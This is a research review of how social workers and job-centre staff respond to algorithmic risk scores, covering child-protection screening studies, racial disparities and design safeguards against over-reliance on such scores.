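Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe how the county uses the tool. State law requires the county to investigate every report that it classifies as abuse. The tool matters for the rest, about 85 per cent of the reports studied, which mainly allege neglect. For these, a call screener reads the allegation, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then reviews the recommendation. The county investigates about 44 per cent of these reports.

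Screeners had access to the same records before 2016, but little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not confirm that screeners had looked at them. Screeners also never learned what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve with experience.

In the first version of the tool, one model estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of cases. Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report.

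The county later dropped the second target. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a family could score high for repeat reports without any serious abuse or neglect. A parent in a custody dispute may call the hotline five times about a child who is safe. Since late 2018 the tool has predicted only whether a court will remove the child from home within two years.

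Rittenhouse and her co-authors define this target as the risk of removal if the county investigates. The risk to the child if nobody visits is different, and decision dependency makes it harder to estimate. A screener who reads a high score as "this child needs a visit" is therefore making an inference that goes beyond what the score measures, though often a reasonable one.

For some high-scoring families, the county also makes investigation the default. In the first version, a placement score of 18 or more for any child made the report a "mandatory screen-in", which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved otherwise. In later versions, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. A supervisor must still approve any decision not to investigate.

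A "Low Risk Protocol" notice recommends against investigating when the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, but screeners can disregard it without approval. The notice initially applied to only 4 per cent of reports. For all other reports, screeners see a score without a recommendation.

### Wrong scores on the screen

For more than a year after launch, a fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the real figures, so a family with a long history could look like one with hardly any. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did, using 27,575 child records from January 2015 to December 2017.

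Staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among cases whose correct score would have made investigation the default.

They did not follow the screen blindly either. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases it marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They corrected some of the errors, but still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those investigations may have been warranted for other reasons.

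Staff coped much better with scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. In the terms used in automation bias research, staff avoided many omission errors but made more commission errors.

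Later outcomes suggest that they were right to worry about the underestimated families. After an investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of these families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not simply confirming it.

Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They could still read the correct history in the county's records, and they had all learned to screen calls without a score. A screener who started after 2016 might depend on the tool more. The recalculated scores also include later corrections to the records, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. An investigation can reveal such facts, which would make the staff who ordered it look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these corrections mattered less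 than the false zeros.

### Fewer injuries without more visits

The fault shows how staff treated incorrect scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether scores from a working tool help children. The trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After hearing a report read aloud, the team looked up the family in a tool much like Allegheny's. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households and no scores for the other households.

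The model used the family's past records, but not the new allegation, to predict foster placement within two years. Staff could look up nearly all of those records themselves. The county set no default, and managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not require it. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

The paper's abstract reports that child injuries fell by 29 per cent. The main analysis, of all 4,681 children, gives a fall of 21 per cent, from about 17 injury-related hospital admissions per 100 children to about 13 (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the index that combined them. All six fell, but none of the falls was significant at the 5 per cent level. The trial is good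 evidence that the score did no harm on average, but weaker evidence of how much it helped.

Oddly, the teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and in both groups the rate hardly varied with the score. But with the tool they chose different families. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The children whom the teams did not investigate also seemed to fare slightly better afterwards when the team had seen a score.

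Suppose ten families all score 15, and the team can visit three of them. Without the scores, the team spends most of the meeting comparing files and visits the three families with the longest histories. With the scores, it can see at once that the histories are about equally worrying, so it compares what the callers said and visits the three children with fresh bruises. The team investigates 30 per cent of the families scoring 15 in both cases, but the second set of visits does more good.

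Grimon and Mills conclude that the score summarised the family's history and freed staff to concentrate on the new allegation, which was not in the model's data, and this is the opposite of automation bias. The meeting notes support this explanation. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often (p = 0.059) and used words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", 4.3 points more often (p = 0.039). Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those that took a long time to discuss. Grimon and Mills cannot exclude the simpler possibility that seeing any number reminded staff to think about the family's past.

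Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, children would have done no better than they did when staff used the score. They call this complementarity, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which arrangement was better.

A milder rule would send someone to every family with a top score, much as Allegheny's default does. Among children with a score of 20 whose families the teams did not visit, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff lacked the score and only 0.1 above when they had it. The rule could therefore have prevented harm before staff had the tool, but would have added little afterwards because they were already finding most of those children.

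### What staff say about a 12

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. A random subset of the teams could see the scores and were told to discuss each report before looking at its score.

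Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between. One staff member called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance of foster placement at each score, which was under 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. The staff never discussed these percentages, although a team could have used them to decide how much risk justified a visit. The teams in Grimon and Mills' trial ignored the percentages too.

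When staff disagreed with the score, they usually explained it away. They said that the tool gave too much weight to old reports or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. Some of these objections were sound, since the model did not use the new report. In one case a team decided against investigating a family with a score of 19, and a caseworker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had made it home from school. But staff also guessed at how the model worked, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

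The team never questioned the score when it agreed with them. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, you're good." This risks counting the same evidence twice, because the team's judgement and the model's score may both have been based on the same old reports.

Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and discussed again how the child had got some cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. Across the transcripts, scores were not significantly associated with decisions. Eiermann and his co-authors found no principled resistance to the tool. Staff may have acted differently because they knew researchers were recording them.

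### Changes at the top and at the bottom

Two further studies found that scores changed decisions, but at opposite ends of the scale. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors used case files to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some of the files, at random, included a risk score. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

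The fall in later reports is encouraging, but reports are a noisy measure of harm. In Grimon and Mills' trial, for example, injuries fell while repeat reports barely changed. More foster placements are not necessarily a benefit either, since a placement can protect a child or separate a family needlessly.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, the tool worked in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Their estimates imply that the score lowered the chance of an investigation by about 9 percentage points for low- and medium-risk reports, with little change for higher-risk ones. The effect was strongest in the first months and then faded, although teams consulted the tool more often over time. Teams may have internalised what they learned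 from the tool, or they may have looked at the score without changing their decisions.

This study is weaker than its size suggests. The data contain about 130,000 observations, but the main estimates use only 6,845. Because timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not separate morning from afternoon meetings before the tool was introduced, so they could not properly check whether the two had always differed. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a difference in the opposite direction from the main estimate. The result seems to depend a good deal on which cases the analysis includes.

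Haim and Vaithianathan also compared families on either side of the cut-offs between colour-coded risk categories. Most cut-offs made no difference. But teams ordered more investigations, including more of the formal kind, when the label changed from "high" in orange to "very high" in red, although the county had never said that red meant "investigate".

### Why the results differ

| Study | County | Evidence | Where decisions changed | Developers' part |
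|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Unnamed, Colorado | Randomised trial, 4,681 children | Within score levels, with no rise at high scores | Supplied scores and random assignments |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Douglas, Colorado | Transcripts, 207 reports | Two cases, scoring 16 and 20 | None among the authors |
| Baron and colleagues | Northampton, Pennsylvania | Randomised evaluation, 4,752 referrals | Highest predicted risk | None among the authors |
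| Haim and Vaithianathan | Unnamed, western US | Morning and afternoon meetings, about 130,000 observations | Low and medium risk | One is an author |

Each of these studies appears to come from a different county. Grimon and Mills do not name theirs, but they mention Douglas County as the site of an earlier, similar tool. Haim and Vaithianathan's county introduced its tool in December 2021, more than a year after the Grimon and Mills trial began, and 17 per cent of the children in its data were Black, compared with 3.6 per cent in the trial. The results therefore cover different places but not very different tools, since the models in the three western counties all predict removal from home within two years and score it from 1 to 20.

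The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A researcher who checked only whether the Colorado teams investigated more high-scoring families would have concluded that the tool had no effect, but hospital records showed that the teams had chosen better among families with similar scores. Haim and Vaithianathan looked mainly at decisions, and the Douglas County transcripts recorded only what people said, so neither could have detected such an improvement. A change in a few decisions per hundred would also be easy to miss in 207 reports.

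The decisions differed too. The Colorado teams chose which families to visit, and many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. In Northampton, supervisors decided which cases to examine more closely, and a high score could lead directly to services. In Allegheny, a high score triggers a default decision, and overriding it requires a supervisor's approval.

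Fear of blame probably matters as well. It should lead staff to act on high scores and disregard low ones, which fits Northampton and the two reversals in Douglas County. It does not fit the western county, where staff seem to have used low scores as a reason to leave families alone. Sharing the blame for mistakes within a team may partly explain this, but it cannot be the full explanation because teams also made the decisions in both Colorado studies.

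Much of this evidence involves the same developers. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) includes a methodology report on the Allegheny tool by Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues. Both also co-wrote the 2026 study of that tool with Rittenhouse. Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland built the tools in both Colorado counties, and Northampton's software seems to have come from the same centre.

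A tool's developers have access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also have a reputation to protect. The best safeguard is to measure outcomes that they do not control. Grimon and Mills, who did not build the tool they studied, took their outcomes from hospital records that the developers had never seen. Haim and Vaithianathan's modest findings, and their frankness about the timestamps, show that developers can study their own tool without overstating its benefits.

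### Racial disparities

In Allegheny County, about 13 per cent of residents are Black, but half of all reports to the child protection hotline involve a Black child. A tool trained on such records could make the imbalance worse. Rittenhouse and her co-authors tested whether this happened using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, excluding those the county must investigate by law.

Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Differences in recorded risk explained some of the gap, but about 6 points remained among reports that would have received the same score. After the county began using the tool, the overall gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in the share of reports that led to a child's removal within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change was among high-risk reports,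 where the default now applied to everyone.

For removals, the researchers could use reports of abuse as a comparison group, because the county investigated all of them both before and after 2016. They had no such group for the decision to investigate, so another change in the county at about the same time could have contributed to that result.

A gap can shrink because the county investigates fewer Black families or more White ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that in the first 17 months, investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for White children. Among the cases that should have been mandatory, investigations rose for both groups, and slightly more for White children. They concluded that the tool had neither significantly reduced nor significantly worsened disparities. The later study covers more years and adjusts for differences between the reports, which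 may be why it found a clearer effect. It argues that both groups gained, because the county missed fewer of the children whom a court later removed, and it investigated fewer families in which no removal followed.

The Colorado trial suggests the same, but the evidence is very thin. When teams could not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When they could see it, the difference nearly disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Gaps in hospital-recorded harm also narrowed by half or more for several disadvantaged groups, but this narrowing is indistinguishable from chance. An earlier version of the paper reported it as highly significant, a result Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software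 error.

Human judgement may have prevented other disparities. Grimon and Mills calculate that if the county had followed the scores automatically, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than its staff did, with no sign that this would have made those children safer. In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that the tools generally widen racial gaps when staff decide whom to investigate. They provide less evidence about poverty. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on tools that staff use after an investigation has begun. Those tools led to more investigation of poorer families in some counties, while disparities shrank in others.

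### The objection from surveillance

Critics such as Virginia Eubanks and Emily Keddell, whom Haim and Vaithianathan cite, have a more basic complaint that the tools extend the state's surveillance of poor families, or offer a technical answer to problems that have other causes.

Much of this objection's strength comes from the choice of data. Allegheny's tool has drawn on public welfare, jail and behavioural-health records. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a county programme leaves a record that a parent who pays a private clinic may not. The model can therefore have more information about the first family's troubles, even if both children are equally safe. A parent who understands this has a reason to avoid asking the county for help.

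Defenders can reply that staff used the same records before the tool existed, and that the share of reports the county investigates did not rise. De-Arteaga and her co-authors also found no evidence that staff were quicker to override the default for families in wealthier neighbourhoods. These are good answers to the charge that the tool caused more investigations or made staff favour the better off, but they do not address the complaint about the data, because families may have the same score for different reasons. If using public services raises a family's score, staff who treat equal scores equally will pass that disadvantage on.

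Studies that judge a tool by whether children are later removed from their families have a similar weakness. The agency that investigates a family also has a large part in deciding whether to remove a child, so removals partly reflect the agency's own decisions. Hospital records are better evidence, but they too depend on who goes to hospital and on what doctors suspect when a child arrives with a broken arm.

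Families also find it hard to object. An Associated Press investigation of the Allegheny tool reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the tool played in a decision. Parents therefore cannot dispute a specific score, even if they think that an old record is wrong or that a private clinic would have left no record.

If the tool does reduce injuries, that is a strong reason to use it, and families would still be under surveillance if staff made the decisions without it. But the benefit goes to children in danger, while much of the harm falls on families whom the county investigates needlessly. This may be unfair to those families even if outcomes improve on average.

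### Job centres in Poland, Switzerland and Austria

In employment services, staff reliance on predictions has ranged from almost total to almost none. In 2014 Poland introduced a computerised system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on their records and interview answers. The profile determined what kinds of help a person could get, and people in the third profile, whom the system rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

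Swiss caseworkers, by contrast, largely ignored a statistical system in an experiment that Behncke, Frölich and Lechner described in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009). The system predicted how each jobseeker would fare after each available programme, such as a training course, and so suggested the best one. In the pilot offices, a random half of the caseworkers received these predictions, but they kept full discretion over the choice.

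The Swiss advice was arguably more useful, because it concerned what would help each person and not just who was likely to struggle. The rules around the predictions probably better explain why staff reacted differently. In Poland, the computer's answer took effect unless a clerk intervened, which took time and might need explaining. Swiss caseworkers had to choose to act on the advice, and faced no consequences if they ignored it. Behncke and colleagues concluded that caseworkers would need stronger incentives to follow such a system.

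Neither result proves that staff relied on the predictions wrongly. Polish clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles. They also entered the interview answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have recorded an answer differently, and the statistics would not have counted this as an override. The Swiss caseworkers hardly used the advice, so the experiment could not show whether following it would have helped their clients. Still, a short questionnaire can capture little about a person's chances of work, so an override rate below 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with careful individual review. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

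Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned a tool that would estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sort people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The service meant to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group, reasoning that the high group would find work anyway and the low group would gain too little. This treats a prediction of whether people will find work as if it were a prediction of how much support would help them. The published model also gave women and older people lower scores, reflecting their chances in the labour market, and this drew heavy criticism.

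The AMS said its advisers would make the final decision. Critics doubted that busy advisers would often depart from the computer's grouping, and Poland's experience gave some support to that doubt. In August 2020 Austria's data-protection authority prohibited the tool before its planned national launch. A court overturned the ban that December, but in December 2023 the country's highest administrative court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. By then the AMS had still not put the tool into regular use.

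## Safeguards in the display and the workflow

To guard against over-reliance, an agency can change what its staff see, when they see it and what they must do before deciding. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most such safeguards into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. An agency can also limit the tool's advice to certain cases, or change how managers treat disagreement with it.

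### Judging before seeing the score

The hotline's software could hide the score until the supervisor has recorded a judgement. A supervisor who hears that the violent ex-partner has moved back in would write "visit" before seeing the score of 20 per cent. The low score could not lead the supervisor to skip the call notes, and the county would have a record of the supervisor's judgement from before they saw it.

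Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Laypeople read witness testimony that pointed to guilt or innocence and rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a rating from a fictitious AI, which was wrong in a third of cases. The first experiment had 150 participants. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of those who judged first gave a correct rating before seeing the AI's, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it.

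Judging first protected people's initial judgement but not their final decision. After judging, this group saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent ended with the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people accepted the wrong rating, but nearly half of all participants chose "medium". In the second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31 per cent of those who judged first and 30 per cent of the others got all three misleading cases right.

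However, Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested, and were most accurate when they made their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's. It is also reasonable for people to move their estimates somewhat towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, which is about right if the two are equally accurate and based on different evidence.

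The main drawback is time. Two extra minutes on each of 200 calls a week would take the supervisor almost seven hours. Teams that had to reach a view without the score might also lose the benefit Grimon and Mills found in a quick summary of the family's history. People may also cling to a judgement once they have written it down, and so ignore good advice.

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose a display that would ask for the user's own probability, show the system's suggestion and its error rates, and calculate an updated probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose a supervisor puts the risk at 40 per cent, and the tool flags 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of safe ones. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by four, so the display would show 73 per cent.

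That answer is right only if the tool's evidence is new to the supervisor. Otherwise the display would count some evidence twice and make the resulting error look precise. The design is still a proposal, and it would need some way to allow for evidence the supervisor already has.

### Prompts that slow people down

Asking people for their own judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts their quick acceptance of advice so that they think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared it with two others, a 30-second wait and a button that people had to press to see the AI's suggestion. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time and explained its suggestions.

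The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the harm, but people still did much worse than those without the AI. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. On these rough figures, it would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that a recorded judgement works better than a simple delay.

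People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so an agency that chose its display based on staff preference might choose badly. On the full task, which included picking a good replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from forcing when the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the safeguards that have improved reliance, though mostly in studies of laypeople. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a test much closer to a court's work, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Prompts may also lose their effect with repetition. A supervisor who sees the same "Have you considered other evidence?" box 200 times a week will probably learn to click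 through it, which a 15-minute experiment would not detect.

### Explanations

An explanation usually lists the facts that raised or lowered a score. Designers hope explanations will help staff spot faulty reasoning and reject the advice, but people may instead take any explanation, whatever it says, as a sign that the model is competent. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

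In five studies with 731 people in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Explanations are more useful to a hotline supervisor for catching errors in the data than for judging the forecast. A supervisor who saw the explanation "earlier reports: none" next to a file listing six would have spotted the false zeros in Allegheny County's tool in seconds. But if the inputs are correct, the explanation gives no quick way to check whether the child will enter foster care within two years.

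Wrong advice can mislead people however the system explains it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasons or with highlighted text. With the bare label, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and online workers 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasons alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly, so fluent reasons may have reduced the benefit of the tutors' expertise.

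### Telling staff what the model leaves out

The supervisor needs to know which facts the score already includes to avoid counting evidence twice. The display could state: "This score estimates the chance of foster placement within two years. It uses earlier reports and benefit records, but not today's call." Such a statement takes little effort to add, and naming the outcome is as important as listing the inputs.

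Telling people what an AI tool has seen does not ensure that they use that information. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists double counted even though they knew what the AI had seen. Many people also fail to take in how a tool works. McLaughlin and Spiess's *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an online hiring experiment in which every screen reminded participants which facts the algorithm lacked. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The researchers did not test the reminder separately, but their main results were stronger among participants who answered every question correctly.

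Displays can also show how uncertain a prediction is. Raees and Papangelis list this among the safeguards that had no effect on how appropriately people relied on AI. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people became less confident when the system was less certain but followed it just as much.

### Advice on some cases only

A tool need not give advice on every case. In the model of recommendations that are costly to defy, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a rule with two cut-offs. At the hotline, the rule might be:

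- recommend "no visit" if the predicted risk is 10 per cent or lower
- make no recommendation if it is between 10 and 40 per cent
- recommend "visit" if it is above 40 per cent.

In the earlier example, the tool advised against visiting the family with the violent ex-partner, so the supervisor sent no one, although the family's risk was 43 per cent. Under the new rule, the tool makes no recommendation about this family because the family's score is 20 per cent. The supervisor's cut-off therefore stays at 25 per cent, below the family's risk, and the supervisor sends a caseworker.

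McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some version of such a rule does at least as well as the better of the person alone and the algorithm alone. This is because the designer can choose the better of two extreme versions. In one, the tool never makes a recommendation, so the person decides as before. In the other, it always recommends the action its prediction supports. A person who fears the penalty for defying a recommendation will do so only with very good reason, so the results are at least as good as following the tool every time. A version that makes recommendations only in some cases may do better than both.

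The guarantee assumes that people feel no pressure when the tool makes no recommendation, that they interpret its advice correctly and that they share the agency's values. Someone who counts evidence twice could still do worse with the tool than without it. The supervisor might also read a 20 per cent score as advice not to visit. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore consider hiding mid-range scores as well, but this discards information and the guarantee then needs further assumptions. Allegheny County's practice of showing most scores without a recommendation lies somewhere in between.

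A middling score is only a rough sign that the person will do better without advice. The 2024 paper describes a more direct rule, called triage, which compares the tool with past unaided decisions. For cases with recorded features X, the tool gives advice only when

Expected loss from following the advice, given X < expected loss from the unaided decision, given X

The table applies the rule to invented results for three groups of 100 families. As before, each visit costs 1 unit and brings a benefit of 4 units if the child would otherwise have come to harm.

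| Score | Unaided supervisors visit | Net gain unaided | Net gain from following the tool | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 families, 1 with a child in danger | −6 | 0 ("no visit") | Gives advice |
| 20% | 28 families, 12 with a child in danger | +20 | 0 ("no visit") | Gives none |
| 60% | 70 families, 45 with a child in danger | +110 | +140 ("visit") | Gives advice |

Triage is the best possible rule if people always follow the advice they get and decide the other cases exactly as they did before, but in practice they do neither. McLaughlin and Spiess split the total loss into the loss under perfect obedience and a "response effect", which covers every way people's reactions raise or lower the loss. An agency can estimate the first part from old records if they include the outcomes, but it has to try the tool with its own staff to learn the response effect.

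### Designing advice around what people know

The hiring experiment shows how much people's responses matter. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictitious applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four algorithms or none.

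| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Triage | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Triage for non-engineers | 80.1% |

The algorithm that gave the best prediction for all applicants would have been right 76 per cent of the time on its own, but it added almost nothing once a person was involved. The most successful algorithm based its recommendations on non-engineers alone, because its designers expected participants to hire engineers whatever it recommended. It advised against applicants with one personality type because most of the non-engineers among them were bad, even though at least half of all applicants with that type were good. It gave advice on every applicant, so withholding advice was not essential, though its lead over triage for non-engineers could be due to chance.

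This approach is harder to use in a real agency. The designers knew exactly what participants could see and how it related to the outcome, but a county has no record of what its supervisors hear on the phone. The advice also works only if people override it in the right cases. If a hotline's tool relied on supervisors to catch obvious emergencies and advised "no visit" for some of them, a new recruit who followed that advice would leave children in danger.

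Selective advice may also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions with an AI's help. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two decisions, chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Everyone received advice on the last two. The 115 people who rated their financial skills most highly accepted that later advice 53 per cent of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier, and 38 per cent of the time if it had not. The rest accepted it 68 per cent of the time in the selective-advice group and 73 per cent of the time in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

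The researchers attribute the rise to a lighter mental burden. But on the two occasions when one group received no advice, the other was advised to pick a different option, even if their own choice was equally good, and this may have annoyed confident people. Accepting the later advice also often meant switching between two equally good options, so higher acceptance was not always an improvement. The result still suggests that an agency could make experienced staff more receptive by giving them less advice. However, this was an online experiment, and selective advice still needs a trial with real caseworkers or judges.

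### Models that pass cases to a person

In a related method called learning to defer, a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. The older approach was to pass the person every case where the model's prediction was uncertain, but this helps only if the person does better on those cases. Madras and colleagues (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models to take account of the person's likely errors and biases too. Their model may keep a hard case because the person would do even worse, or hand over a fairly easy one because the person almost never gets it wrong.

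Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat passing a case to the expert as one more answer the model can choose. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their training method leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert. The method requires examples of the expert's past decisions, but not a separate theory of how the expert thinks.

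Both methods let the model decide the cases it keeps, which an agency cannot allow if a person must make every decision. The agency could instead use the same calculation to decide which calls supervisors should spend most time on. But a model trained on past decisions may misjudge new staff, and experienced staff may behave differently when they receive only hard cases. The agency also needs to know the outcomes of both kinds of decision, and selective labels often make this impossible. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the uncertainty of language models is harder to estimate reliably than that of earlier predictive models.

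### Time, reasons and feedback

All these safeguards depend on staff having time to disagree with the model. If the hotline does not have time for a slow procedure on all 200 calls, it could use one for calls with middling scores, where one new fact can most easily change the decision. It should also use the procedure on a random sample of low-scoring calls, since otherwise nobody would discover which dangerous families the model misses.

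Many agencies, including those in Kentucky and Allegheny County, ask staff for reasons or approval only when they depart from the tool. In Catalonia, an official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to validate the change. These rules can stop careless overrides, but they also make it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree. Asking for reasons in every case would remove that incentive to agree but add paperwork, and staff might soon paste in the same sentence each time.

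Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and an auditor or committee look at any discrepancy. At the hotline, a colleague could review every case in which the supervisor's first judgement differed from the tool's advice, whatever the supervisor finally decided. The supervisor could not then avoid a review by changing the decision to match the advice. Reviewers would need to see the evidence before the score, or they too might defer to the score.

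Feedback on the outcomes of individual cases can mislead. If a supervisor rightly sends caseworkers to the 28 families whose violent ex-partner has returned, and the visits prevent harm, every visit will look needless. One terrible case can also distort later decisions, as it seemed to do for the less skilled bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. Supervisors would learn more from outcome rates for large groups of similar families, with and without visits, than from a list of individual successes and failures.

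Staff can help most before the county buys or builds the tool. They know what callers mention that isn't in any database, which records are out of date and what a "good outcome" in the files may hide. Trying out the display with them would also show whether they understand it. Wolczynski and colleagues tested and revised their instructions with 360 people before their experiment began, and similar testing would be sensible for a tool that will affect families. But caseworkers may favour familiar measures, and they cannot speak for the families whom the tool will score.

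### Monitoring more than overrides

Managers can easily monitor how often staff override the tool, but they cannot tell from this rate whether staff rely on it too much. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 per cent of the time, while only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. This could reflect blind obedience, but officials could also have good reason to accept the label, because a group with an 18 per cent reoffending rate may still be much more dangerous than other prisoners. The extra approval needed to change a label may also deter some officials who disagree.

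A higher rate would not be reassuring either, since the better and worse bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had similar override rates. To find out whether staff rely on a score too much, a county needs to know what they would have done without it and whether the score improved their decisions. The table lists some ways to learn more.

| Check | What the county can learn | Main weakness |
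|---|---|---|
| Record judgements before the score appears | How often staff change their minds, and in which direction | Staff may enter a careless first answer |
| Hide the score on a random tenth of calls | How much the score changes decisions and later harm | Small effects take many cases to detect |
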